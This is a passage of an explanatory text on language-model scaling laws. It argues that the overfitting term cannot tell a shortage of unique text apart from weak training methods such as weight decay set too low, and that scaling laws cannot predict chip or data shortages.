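Over several years the law's constants change, and it then can't distinguish a shortage of data from a weakness in algorithms. The overfitting term is c·N^γ/U^δ, so a developer can shrink it by finding more text or by finding a method with a lower c. With δ at 0.85, cutting c by 70 per cent has the same effect as having about four times as much unique text. Stronger weight decay cut the corresponding constant in the law of Lovelace and colleagues by about 70 per cent. Researchers could have attributed the whole loss from overfitting to a lack of text before this result, which suggested that much of it came from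 weight decay being set too low.

A floor such as the 3.00 in the worked example is therefore a limit for one billion tokens and one method. To call it a data limit, you also have to show that better methods are unavailable or cost more than new text, and no scaling law contains that information.

The law also takes N, T and U as given, so it can predict how much the loss will rise if a developer runs short of chips or text, but not whether the developer will run short. Explaining a slowdown across the industry would require forecasts of chip and text supplies, along with experiments that change model size, training time, unique text and method one at a time. Researchers have published such experiments for small models, but companies rarely publish even the amount of text they used to train the largest ones.
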